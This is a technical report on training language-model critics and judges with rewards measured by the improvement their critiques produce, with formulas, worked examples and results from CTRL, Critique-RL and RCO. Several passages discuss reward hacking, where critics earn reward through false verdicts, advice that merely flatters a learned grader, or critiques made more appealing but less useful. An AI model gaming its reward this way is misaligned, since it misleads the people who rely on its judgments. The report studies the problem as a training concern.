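# Rewarding critiques by the improvements they produce, and training generators and judges together

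## How a model is trained to criticise and to judge

A language model can often improve an answer after receiving good criticism from a person, another language model, or itself in a second role. Since about 2022, researchers have trained models specifically to write such criticism. They first relied on human critics and raters, and more recently have measured how each critique affects the answer. A model that can find faults in answers can also score them, and developers need scores to train the model that writes the answers. One training process might therefore improve both the writing and the judging of answers, though researchers disagree about how far it does. Most of their experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and use open models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

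The generator, also called the actor, policy or solver, is the model that writes and revises answers. A judge is a model that assesses answers by giving a verdict, a score or a preference between two of them. A critic is a judge that also explains what is wrong with an answer and how to fix it.

### One round of critique and revision

Suppose the question, *x*, asks for a Python function that returns the largest number in a list. The generator's first answer, *y₀*, is this:

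```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The code works on most lists people would try, but it fails on [-4, -2], where no element exceeds the starting value and the function returns 0. The critic receives the question and the code and writes a critique, *c*: "Incorrect. In a list of negative numbers nothing is larger than 0, so start from the first element instead." The generator then receives the question, its own code and the critique, and writes a revised answer, *y₁*, in which the second line reads `best = numbers[0]`. Finally, a grader runs both versions on a set of test lists with known results. If *R(y)* is 1 for an answer that passes every test and 0 otherwise, then *R(y₀)* = 0 and *R(y₁)* = 1.

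The critique in this example contains a verdict ("Incorrect") and some advice, which draw on different abilities. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the first ability discriminability, which is how accurately a critic tells good answers from bad ones, and the second helpfulness, which is how much its critiques improve the revised answer.

A critique can have a correct verdict without helping the generator, and the reverse is also possible. A critic might write "Incorrect. The function fails on some inputs, please check it again." The verdict is right, but the critique doesn't mention negative numbers, so the generator may well rewrite the loop and still start from 0. Another critic might write "Correct. As a matter of style, start from the first element of the list and not from 0." That verdict is wrong, but a generator that follows the advice ends up with working code.

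Something similar happens with real models. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained separate classifiers to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, their critics still named the planted bug about 54 per cent of the time. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. A first stage of training made their coding critic clearly better at judging, but the pass rate after revision was 8.36 per cent, the same as with an untrained critic.

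Discriminability is easy to measure if the grader's results are available: count how often the verdict agrees with them. Helpfulness takes slightly more care, because a critique can do harm as well as good. If a share *a* of first answers is right, revision keeps a share *k* of those right, and it repairs a share *m* of the wrong ones, then accuracy after revision is

$$a \cdot k + (1-a) \cdot m.$$

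Suppose, for illustration, that a generator is right 60 per cent of the time and a critic's advice leads it to fix 30 per cent of its wrong answers. If revision also spoils 5 per cent of the right answers, accuracy rises to 69 per cent. If it spoils 20 per cent of them, accuracy stays at 60 per cent. A critic that can't recognise a right answer is therefore likely to give poor advice, at least when the generator usually follows it.

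The critic's verdict also matters outside training, where there is often no grader to decide whether to revise an answer and when to stop. Xi and colleagues point out that many earlier methods assumed a perfect checker at this stage, so the critic could skip judging and concentrate on advice.

### Turning a reward into training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, some procedure gives each one a score, called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This suits critiques because a good critique can take many forms, and nobody has to write the ideal one beforehand.

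A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematical model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each input the model produces a group of *G* outputs with rewards *r₁* to *r_G*. Each output then gets an "advantage", which measures how it did relative to its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

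Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a limit discourages large changes in a single update. Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of the faulty function above, and two of them lead to revisions that pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successful critiques each get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If all eight had succeeded or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the critic would learn nothing from that question. Xie and colleagues consider this a benefit, because it concentrates training on problems where the quality of the critique affects the result.

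Training on reward alone can push a model towards odd text that happens to score well. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The trainer keeps a frozen reference copy of the model, usually as it stood before this stage of training, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

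where π_θ is the model in training, π_ref the reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which a learned reward is accurate, and it preserves variety in what the model writes. Practice differs, though. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes the penalty in its account of GRPO, while *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations set β to zero and drop it.

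Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed as a simpler route. It needs no numerical rewards, only pairs of outputs for the same input, one preferred (*y_w*) and one rejected (*y_l*), and it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

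where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The effect is to raise the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference copy, with the largest corrections on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. For a critic, a pair could consist of two critiques of the same answer, of which only one led to a successful revision.

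### Where the grade comes from

All of this requires a grader, and how far anyone can trust the grader depends heavily on the task. The grader is a test suite for the list function and an answer key for a sum. Both are outside checks, meaning evidence about an answer's quality that neither the generator nor the trained judge can alter. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats reinforcement learning on such verifiable tasks as a separate branch of training from the older one, which learns from human preferences and developed around problems nobody could specify precisely.

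An outside check can still be incomplete. If the test suite for the list function contained no list of negative numbers, the faulty first answer would pass, and a critic that correctly objected to it would look mistaken.

Open-ended tasks are harder because no test suite exists for a letter of condolence or a summary of a short story. People can compare two versions, and their labels provide an outside check, but Wu (2025) observes in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods, that such labels take a lot of resources and may not scale across tasks. The common substitute is a model that imitates human preferences, or a general language model with instructions for grading. Trainers can freeze this grader, but they can't as easily stop the training process from finding answers that it overrates. Lambert calls this kind of reward "at best a proxy objective" and warns that it can be over-optimised.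 A critic could then earn its reward with advice that makes a letter longer or more polished in ways that raise the grader's score but don't improve the letter. Most of the experiments are in coding and mathematics, and their results don't automatically carry over to open-ended tasks.

### From rated critiques to measured improvement

The first large efforts to train critics relied on people at every step. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had human labellers write critiques of summaries, judge whether critiques were valid, and use them to rewrite the summaries. They then trained models to imitate this work. They used "helpfulness" to mean that a labeller judged a critique valid and useful, not that revision produced a measured gain. When a summary contained a deliberately hidden flaw, labellers found it 45 per cent of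 the time with the model's critiques and 27 per cent without them.

On the summaries, the paper's models were better at recognising poor answers than at explaining what was wrong with them, and this gap showed no sign of closing as the models grew. It remains a concern in the field.

Two years later McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, moved from imitation to reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a model that criticises code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in model-written programs and rated several critiques of each program. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model rated highly. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers in 63 per cent of comparisons. But CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than the human reviewers did.

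Contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique by hand, and collecting the ratings took several months. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary faulty code was better, but they agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug to check against. This is largely why the team planted bugs, and critics trained without the planted bugs did far worse. Saunders and colleagues had a similar problem. Their labellers agreed on which critique was more helpful only about 75 per cent of the time, and their paper lists the need for "a lot of human data" among the obstacles to repeating the work.

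A deeper problem with ratings is that a critique can please a reader without being useful. McAleese and colleagues tested usefulness directly in one experiment. They showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, with model-written critiques of both. The contractors had twenty minutes to pick the one that passed, and the critiques did not help them significantly. The critic was an early version and the problems were difficult, so the result is limited evidence of how good critics can become, but it does show that a critique's rating is different from its measured effect.

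The newer approach rewards a critique according to its measured effect on the revised answer. Xie and colleagues, whose method for training coding critics is called CTRL, reason that the quality of a critique is hard to assess directly, whereas the revised program either passes its tests or doesn't, so nobody has to read the critique to grade it. This kind of reward has no settled name. Xi and colleagues write of "indirect" rewards and, for one version, a "refinement reward"; other papers use "critique utility" or "outcome gain". This report calls them all "diagnostic rewards", which is not a standard term. The simplest version uses *R(y₁)*, the grade of the revised answer, and another uses the gain over the first answer's grade, *R(y₁)* − *R(y₀)*. Under GRPO these two are equivalent whenever all the critiques in a group concern the same first answer, because *R(y₀)* is then a constant and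 drops out when the group mean is subtracted.

The first of two disputes is whether a reward for improvement also teaches a critic to judge. It arguably should, because advice that repairs wrong answers and leaves right ones alone seems to require telling them apart. But a critic can also earn the reward with a false verdict. Suppose the list function had been right from the start, and the critic had written "Incorrect. The loop skips the last element." If the generator checks the loop, finds nothing to change and returns the same code, the tests pass and the critic receives the full *R(y₁)*. Xi and colleagues report that critics trained only on the results of revision became more helpful while their discriminability stayed poor. They add a verdict reward, which the critic receives when its verdict matches the known grade of the first answer, whatever happens in revision.

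The second dispute is about whether to train the generator and the judge together (joint optimisation). Both CTRL and Critique-RL keep the generator fixed while the critic learns. That is simpler, but a generator that keeps improving will make new kinds of mistakes, and a judge trained on the old ones may miss them. *DeepSeekMath* raised this concern about learned reward models and addressed it by repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh output from the generator. If each model's training also feeds the other's, the judge's standards change while they are being used to reward the generator. Both models could improve, or they could converge on wrong answers, and the rewards inside the loop would look much the same in either case.

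## The case for rewarding critiques by the improvement they produce

People often disagree about whether a critique is good, but they can usually tell whether an answer got better. This is the main reason to grade the revised answer instead of the critique. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students compare critiques by different models, then the revised answers those critiques led to, each time choosing the better one or calling a tie. Pairs of students agreed about the critiques 58.5 to 63 per cent of the time, and about the revisions 73.5 to 79.5 per cent of the time.

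The contrast is sharper in programming and mathematics, where the grader needs no human labels, so Xie and colleagues use revision as a "proxy task" for criticism. *RL4F* (2023) took this approach before their system, CTRL, by pairing a small trainable critic with OpenAI's far larger GPT-3, whose weights stayed frozen. A separate critic can work with a model already in public use, leaves that model's other abilities intact, and costs much less to train.

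### What CTRL maximises

CTRL also keeps the generator fixed. Write *z* for a problem together with a first answer, *Q_θ(c|z)* for the probability that a critic with weights θ writes the critique *c*, and *π(y|z,c)* for the probability that the generator then writes the revised answer *y*. The probability of each revised answer is an average over all the critiques that the critic might have written:

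$$\pi_\theta(y|z) = \sum_c Q_\theta(c|z)\,\pi(y|z,c)$$

Training maximises the expected grade of the revised answer:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|z)}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_z \sum_c Q_\theta(c|z)\, s(c), \qquad s(c) = \sum_y \pi(y|z,c)\,R(y)$$

Here *s(c)* is the chance that revision succeeds once the generator has read the critique. Since θ appears only in *Q_θ*, the trainers don't need access to the generator's weights and could use a commercial model through its ordinary interface. The gradient, which is the direction in which to change the critic's weights, is

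$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q_\theta}\big[s(c)\,\nabla\log Q_\theta(c|z)\big].$$

Rewarding critiques by the improvement they produce means sampling a critique, measuring how well the generator does with it, and making the critique's wording more probable in proportion to that success.

The difficulty is that nobody knows *s(c)*. The trainers see a few critiques out of an enormous number of possible ones, and for each of them they see a revision that either passes or fails. Xie and colleagues express the problem as a variance that grows with the number of possible critiques multiplied by the number of possible revisions. That is a rough scaling argument. For a pass-or-fail grade, the variance of the reward for a given first answer also splits exactly into two parts:

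$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}_c\big(s(c)\big) + \mathbb{E}_c\big[s(c)(1-s(c))\big]$$

Differences between critiques account for the first term, which is what the critic should learn from. The second term is luck in the revision.

Xie and colleagues began with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method. PPO trains an additional "value network" to predict the eventual reward from partly written text, so that an update can reinforce some parts of an output and discourage others. The network's predictions were unstable. The researchers' explanation is that a critique's accuracy, completeness and constructiveness depend on one another, which makes it hard to tell which sentence earned the reward. They switched to GRPO, which has no value network and compares whole critiques of the same answer. CTRL samples eight critiques for each first answer and one revision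 for each critique.

### How many revisions each critique needs

Suppose a critic writes four critiques of one faulty program, and the generator revises the program five times after each of them.

| Critique | Revisions that pass | Success rate | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | +1.26 |
| B | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | −0.63 |
| C | 0 of 5 | 0 | −1.26 |
| D | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | +0.63 |

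The mean success rate is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.32, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training makes critiques like A and D more likely, and the push is twice as strong for A.

With only one revision per critique, each reward would be 0 or 1. The standard error of an estimated success rate is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*M*), where *p* is the true rate and *M* the number of revisions. At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.5 for one revision and 0.22 for five. If the rates in the table are the true ones, D would score higher than B only 48 per cent of the time with one revision each, tie with it 44 per cent of the time and score lower 8 per cent of the time. Real differences between the four critiques would contribute 0.10 to the variance of these single-revision rewards, and luck would contribute 0.14. Five revisions each would cut the contribution of luck to 0.028.

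Errors of this kind largely cancel over thousands of problems, so one revision per critique can still work, and trainers may prefer to use their budget for more critiques or more problems. Yu and colleagues use five revisions per critique, and *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses eight. Yu and colleagues also tested the minimum for their method, two critiques per answer and one revision per critique. Their results were slightly but consistently worse, though still better than those of critics trained on direct ratings of critiques.

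Sampling revisions takes a lot of compute, though. Tang and colleagues trained their critic for 600 steps on verdicts alone, which requires no revisions, and sampled revisions only in the last 300 steps.

### Right and wrong answers as a Markov chain

To describe what a critic does over several rounds, Xie and colleagues use a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. An answer is either right or wrong. The probability that a right answer stays right after revision is *p_cc*, and the probability that a wrong answer becomes right is *p_cw*. If *a_t* is the share of right answers after *t* rounds, then

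$$a_{t+1} = a_t\,p_{cc} + (1-a_t)\,p_{cw},$$

which is the formula for accuracy after revision from the introduction, applied again and again. If the two probabilities never change, the share of right answers settles at *p_cw*/(1 − *p_cc* + *p_cw*), wherever it started.

Xie and colleagues simulated a generator that starts out right 10 per cent of the time. Their weak critic has *p_cc* = 0.7 and *p_cw* = 0.15, and their strong critic has 0.9 and 0.3. By the formula, the share of right answers would level off at 33 per cent with the weak critic and 75 per cent with the strong one. They then added an imperfect checker that picks one answer from all the attempts. A poor checker with a strong critic did better than a good checker choosing among independent attempts without a critic. They take this as a reason to work on the advice in critiques, whereas much earlier research concentrated on scoring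 answers.

### What the reward added in CTRL

The critic and generator in CTRL's main experiments both start from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model. Xie and colleagues chose this size after a trial in which untrained critics received the test results. Critique and revision lowered the pass rate by a third when both models had 7 billion parameters, and raised it by half when both had 32 billion. Most later studies use smaller models, which may therefore be harder to turn into useful critics.

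Training has two stages. In the first, a model writes critiques using a hint about how the program did in testing, such as a failed input with the expected and actual outputs. The researchers discard critiques that mention the hint, then fine-tune the critic to write the rest without seeing the hints. The second stage applies GRPO with the diagnostic reward on 18,820 competitive programming problems. The results below are percentages of all the problems in CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems.

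| Source of the critique | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | – | – | 7.88 |
| Untrained critic | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 3.88 | 0.00 | 11.76 |
| CTRL after fine-tuning | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| CTRL after reinforcement learning | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |
| The same critic, three rounds | 8.12 | 0.85 | 15.15 |

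The fully trained critic, which sees no test results, does as well as an untrained critic that sees them. Most of the improvement from training comes from the diagnostic reward, since fine-tuning alone did not raise the pass rate.

Almost two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from spoiling fewer right answers. The final critic spoiled 2.2 points fewer right answers than the fine-tuned one and repaired 1.2 points more wrong ones. In terms of the Markov chain, *p_cc* was about 0.77 for the untrained critic, 0.62 after fine-tuning and 0.89 after reinforcement learning, which is close to the value for the "strong" critic in the simulation. But *p_cw* rose only from about 0.025 to 0.05, far below even the simulated "weak" critic, so most wrong programs stayed wrong.

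The chain also overestimates the gains from further rounds. If the probabilities stayed at the final critic's first-round values, the pass rate would be about 17.8 per cent after three rounds and 22 per cent after five. The measured rates were 15.15 and 16.24 per cent. One likely reason is that the easy repairs happen first, so the remaining wrong answers are to harder problems. The procedure also stops once the critic judges an answer "Correct", so a wrong answer that gets this verdict is never repaired.

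Because spoiled answers matter so much, some later work gives each transition its own reward. A reward that depends only on the final grade treats a right answer turned wrong the same as one that was wrong all along. *ReCrit* (2026), which trains models on scientific reasoning, gives the largest bonus for turning a wrong answer right and the largest penalty for turning a right answer wrong. Keeping a right answer earns a smaller bonus, and staying wrong carries little penalty, on the grounds that it usually reflects the limits of the model's ability.

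CTRL's gains were smaller where the generator was already good. One round of critique raised the pass rate from 30.54 to 33.21 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and from 77.83 to 78.84 per cent on MBPP+, a set of basic ones. On LiveCodeBench, the timeout rate rose from 10.54 to 16.61 per cent after revision.

The critic could also help a stronger generator, which matters if weaker models are to supervise more capable ones. With OpenAI's GPT-4o writing and revising the programs, the critic raised the pass rate on CodeContests from 20.61 to 23.03 per cent after one round and to 25.45 per cent after five. When GPT-4o criticised its own work, the pass rate was still 20.61 per cent after five rounds. Xie and colleagues present this transfer to more powerful models as one of the main results in their summary for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.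 It doesn't hold on every benchmark, though. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o reached 33.39 per cent after one round with the trained critic, compared with 35.36 per cent with the untrained version.

CTRL's two stages differ in more than the reward, so comparing them doesn't fully isolate the reward's effect. An experiment by Tang and colleagues comes closer. They trained a 14-billion-parameter critic on mathematics, first by fine-tuning it and then by using reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. They then continued training two versions of the critic with the same settings, except that one was also rewarded for successful revisions. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the generator's accuracy after revision was 21.2 per cent with the extra reward and 19.6 per cent without it. Accuracy was also higher with the extra reward on two other sets of competition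 problems, by 1.3 and 2.1 points. The earlier stage of rewarding only correct verdicts had produced a larger gain on AIME 2025, from 15.0 to 18.5 per cent.

Critiques may not be the best use of the extra computation. In their 2022 experiments on summaries, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques improved revision only when they sampled several critiques and selected the most helpful. This worked about as well as sampling several answers and selecting the best, with roughly equal computation. Sampling several revisions without critiques and selecting the best seemed to work better than either. They did not train their critics on the results of revision, so a modern critic trained this way might well do better in the same comparison.

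### Critique utility for tasks without tests

Yu and colleagues extend the idea to tasks that have no test suite. Their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), defines the "critique utility" of a critique as the probability that the revised answer is better than the first one. To estimate it, they sample *N* = 4 critiques of each answer and *M* = 5 revisions for each critique. A fixed judge, the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, compares every revision *y_ij* with the first answer *y₀*:

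$$\mathrm{CU}(c_i) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{PS}(y_{ij}, y_0)$$

The preference score PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the first answer. Language models often favour whichever answer they read first, so the judge makes each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. That comes to 40 comparisons for every first answer.

RCO doesn't use GRPO. It begins with the KL-penalised objective from the introduction, with critique utility as the reward, and with *p* as the critic before training. A known result gives the critic that maximises this objective:

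$$p^*(c) = \frac{p(c)\,\exp(\mathrm{CU}(c)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{CU}(c_i)/\beta)$$

The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO avoids having to compute it by looking only at the difference between two outputs, whereas RCO estimates it from the four sampled critiques. Taking logarithms then yields a numerical target for each critique, and training minimises the squared distance from that target:

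$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(c_i)}{p(c_i)} - \left[\frac{\mathrm{CU}(c_i)}{\beta} - \log Z\right]\right)^2$$

This can lead to different updates from GRPO's. Suppose critiques A to D above had utilities equal to their success rates. With β = 0.1, the value Yu and colleagues use, the targets are about +1.26, −4.74, −6.74 and −0.74. Critique A should become about 3.5 times as likely as before and critique D about half as likely, whereas GRPO would reinforce D. The smaller β is, the more the critic's probability concentrates on the best critique in each group.

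Yu and colleagues trained five critics of 7 to 13 billion parameters on dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. They compared them mainly with critics trained by DPO on the same 72-billion-parameter judge's preferences between critiques. When GPT-4 judged the test results, average critique utility was 8 to 15 points higher than for the untrained critics, on a scale where 100 means that every revision beats the first answer. The critic built on Llama 3 8B scored 75.8 untrained, 84.3 with their method and 72.9 after training on preferences between critiques. Generators that revised their answers without any critique scored 72.6, which was higher than the scores for three of the five untrained critics.

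Here a model both supplied the reward and measured the result, so results on problems with answer keys are more convincing. Training raised the accuracy of answers revised with the same critic's help from 58.11 to 70.97 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 25.36 to 32.31 per cent on the harder MATH set. The improvement on basic programming problems was under two percentage points.

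The human comparisons suggest why preferences between critiques make a poor reward. The students preferred RCO's critiques to the untrained critic's by 31 points (the share of wins minus the share of losses), but to the DPO-trained critic's by only 8.5, which suggests that DPO had made the critiques considerably more appealing. Yet RCO's lead on the revised answers was 22.5 points over the untrained critic and 20.5 over the DPO-trained one, so the more appealing critiques had barely improved the revisions. Yu and colleagues found that the DPO-trained critics wrote richer analyses but vaguer suggestions.

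RCO's results don't seem to depend much on which judge supplies the reward. Training with each of four judges, including GPT-4o, produced critics with utilities between 83.6 and 84.7, and using the critic's own base model as the judge gave 82.6. Only PairRM gave a clearly lower utility, 77.5, and it picks the better of two answers just 54.2 per cent of the time on a standard test. Small critics could also help a large generator. Llama 3 70B reached a utility of 87.5 when it revised its own answers unaided, 81.5 with critiques from Llama 2 7B before RCO training, and 92.1 with critiques from the same model after RCO training.

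Neither the judge in RCO nor the tests in CTRL take the critique itself into account. The "outcome-gain" reward in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), which uses the same scale of 1, 0.5 and 0, doesn't either. The critic is therefore rewarded even when the generator repairs an answer for reasons unrelated to the critique.

### Turning improvement into a lesson in judging

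Researchers have three main ways of deriving a training target for judging from the results of revision.

The simplest option is to train on the whole critique, including the verdict, as CTRL does. Its critiques consist of an analysis, some suggestions and a closing verdict. GRPO applies one advantage to all of this text, so it reinforces the verdict whenever the critique as a whole does well. In the worked example, the first program is faulty. Suppose critiques A and D give the true verdict, "Incorrect", and B and C give the false verdict, "Correct". The advantages attached to "Incorrect" add up to about +1.9 and those attached to "Correct" to about −1.9, so the update favours the true verdict. But if A and C give the true verdict instead, both sums are zero, and the group has no overall effect on the verdict. The critic therefore learns to judge only to the extent that true verdicts and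 successful revisions occur together.

Another approach uses revision to select critiques for the critic to imitate. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write critiques of faulty mathematical solutions. The generator revised each solution ten times, and they kept a critique only if more than 30 per cent of the revisions were correct. If the generator repairs a solution one time in ten whatever the critique contains, this rule keeps a worthless critique about 1 per cent of the time, whereas a rule requiring only one success would keep it 65 per cent of the time. *MMC* (2025) applies a similar filter to critiques of reasoning about images, requiring at least three successes in ten. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), which filters critiques to train a generator, also checks each one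 for relevance, because a correct final answer doesn't prove that the critique was responsible.

On MATH, an 8-billion-parameter critic trained to imitate the selected critiques could tell whether a solution contained an error 75.7 per cent of the time, and it helped the generator correct 16.2 per cent of wrong answers. Selecting critiques by revision only partly explains the first figure, because much of what the critic learned about judging came from known labels. Correct solutions needed no repair, so the researchers kept a critique of one only if GPT-4o had marked every step as correct. For faulty solutions, they also gave GPT-4o a reference solution.

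Revision can also provide training data for a judge. If the grader marks the first answer wrong and the revised one right, the two form a preference pair, and a judge can learn to pick the better one. Existing methods for training judges on preference pairs would apply directly. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) samples several written judgments of each pair and uses DPO to favour those that pick the right answer. *J1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct choice, and presents each pair in both orders so that position doesn't reveal the answer. Neither method took its pairs from critique and revision.

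In pairs like these, the revised answer may differ from the first attempt in ways unrelated to quality, such as being longer or mentioning a correction. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) warns of a similar problem with preference pairs made by deliberately inserting errors into good answers. Reward models trained on such pairs tend to learn the patterns that distinguish edited text from the original, and often generalise poorly. A judge trained on revisions could similarly learn to recognise second drafts rather than better answers.

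### How much judging the critics learned

RCO provides the most encouraging evidence that a diagnostic reward can teach judging. Yu and colleagues tested their critics on RewardBench, where a model has to choose the better of two answers, a task the critics were not trained on. All five critics improved, by 4.1 to 7.9 points, and the one built on Llama 3 8B went from 69.7 to 77.6 per cent. Training on preferences between critiques made two of the five worse. However, RCO's reward came from a judge that scores 86.1 per cent on RewardBench, so the critics may have learned some of that judge's preferences.

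CTRL's critic also did reasonably well as a judge. Xie and colleagues tested it on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult comparisons between answers by GPT-4o. They had it criticise each answer several times and chose the answer that it more often judged "Correct". This choice was right 64.3 per cent of the time, which they describe as competitive with stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the critic was trained only on programming. But the critic had by then completed both stages of training, and the first stage had taught it from test results.

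On CodeContests, the untrained critic scored 61.19 in macro F1 for judging whether programs pass or fail. For passing and failing programs separately, this measure combines the share the critic finds with how often it is right when it claims to have found one, then averages the two results. Fine-tuning on critiques informed by test results raised the score to 68.55, and reinforcement learning with the diagnostic reward raised it to 69.10. So about 93 per cent of the gain in judging came from fine-tuning, before the diagnostic reward was in use, whereas most of the gain in the pass rate after revision came from reinforcement learning.

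The two scores behind the average moved in opposite directions during reinforcement learning. The score for one kind of program rose from 41.26 to 45.02, and the score for the other fell from 95.54 to 93.19. The paper labels the first kind as failing programs, but the labels may be reversed. Only about 8 per cent of the generator's first answers pass, and on such a set no critic could score 95.54 on the few passing programs and 41.26 on the failing majority. If the labels are reversed, the diagnostic reward made the critic slightly better at recognising programs that work, which would fit the sharp drop in spoiled answers.

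Half a point is still a very small gain for a method whose reward is supposed to depend on telling right answers from wrong ones. It is consistent with Xi and colleagues' results for three different improvement rewards in *Critique-RL*. Some developers no longer rely on the diagnostic reward to teach judging. The critic in *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts that combine images and text, earns one reward when a frozen generator improves its answer and another for scoring correct answers higher than incorrect ones.

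## The case that verdicts need a reward of their own

Critics trained with a diagnostic reward may learn little about judging because their trainers chose the wrong version of that reward. Xi and colleagues tried three versions before they added a verdict reward. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a critic built on Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They built the generator on the same base model and had already fine-tuned it to follow critiques faithfully when revising.

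### Conservative and aggressive critics

The first two rewards, the grade of the revised answer and the change in grade, are the ones from the introduction. The third favours repairs, giving 1.0 when a wrong answer is corrected and only 0.2 when a right answer stays right.

| First answer → revised answer | Grade of revision | Change in grade | Repair-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
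| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With the first two rewards, the critic became conservative. The generator changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it didn't correct many more wrong answers, because the critic's feedback was mostly to leave answers unchanged. With the third reward, the critic became aggressive, and the generator corrected more wrong answers but still spoiled too many right ones. In all three runs, the critic's verdicts got better on one kind of first answer, right or wrong, and worse on the other.

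A calculation shows how the rewards could have this effect. Suppose 60 per cent of first answers are right. One critic never prompts a change. An aggressive critic leads the generator to repair 40 per cent of wrong answers but also to spoil 30 per cent of right ones. A third critic judges well, so the generator makes the same repairs and spoils nothing. Their average rewards are:

| Critic | Grade of revision | Change in grade | Repair-weighted |
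|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0.60 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Aggressive | 0.58 | −0.02 | 0.244 |
| Judges well | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Under the first two rewards, the aggressive critic does slightly worse than one that changes nothing. Under the third, it earns twice as much, because repairing an answer adds 1.0 and spoiling one subtracts only 0.2. A critic could spoil almost five right answers for every repair and still gain reward overall.

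The critic that judges well gets the highest reward in every column, so none of these rewards favours poor judgment in principle. The difficulty is probably in learning to judge well. A critic might be unable to check the working reliably but have a rough idea of how likely an answer is to be right. With the repair and spoiling rates above, the first reward makes it worth urging a change whenever that probability is below 57 per cent, and the third whenever it is below 87 per cent. A critic can move its threshold without learning any mathematics, and raising it catches more wrong answers but also condemns more right ones, which is the trade-off Xi and colleagues observed.

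### When the three rewards are the same

The choice between these rewards matters less than it appears to, and with some training methods it doesn't matter at all. All three can be written in terms of the two grades:

$$r_1 = R(y_1), \qquad r_2 = R(y_1) - R(y_0), \qquad r_3 = \big(1 - 0.8\,R(y_0)\big)\,R(y_1)$$

The introduction's point about the first two rewards, that they are equivalent under GRPO when every critique in a group concerns the same first answer, extends to the third. With *R(y₀)* constant, each reward has the form *u* + *v·R(y₁)* with *v* greater than zero. Subtracting the group mean removes *u*, and dividing by the standard deviation removes *v*:

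$$A_i = \frac{(u + vR_i) - (u + v\bar{R})}{v\,\mathrm{std}(R)} = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

The three rewards therefore produce identical advantages, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that many programs add to the denominator.

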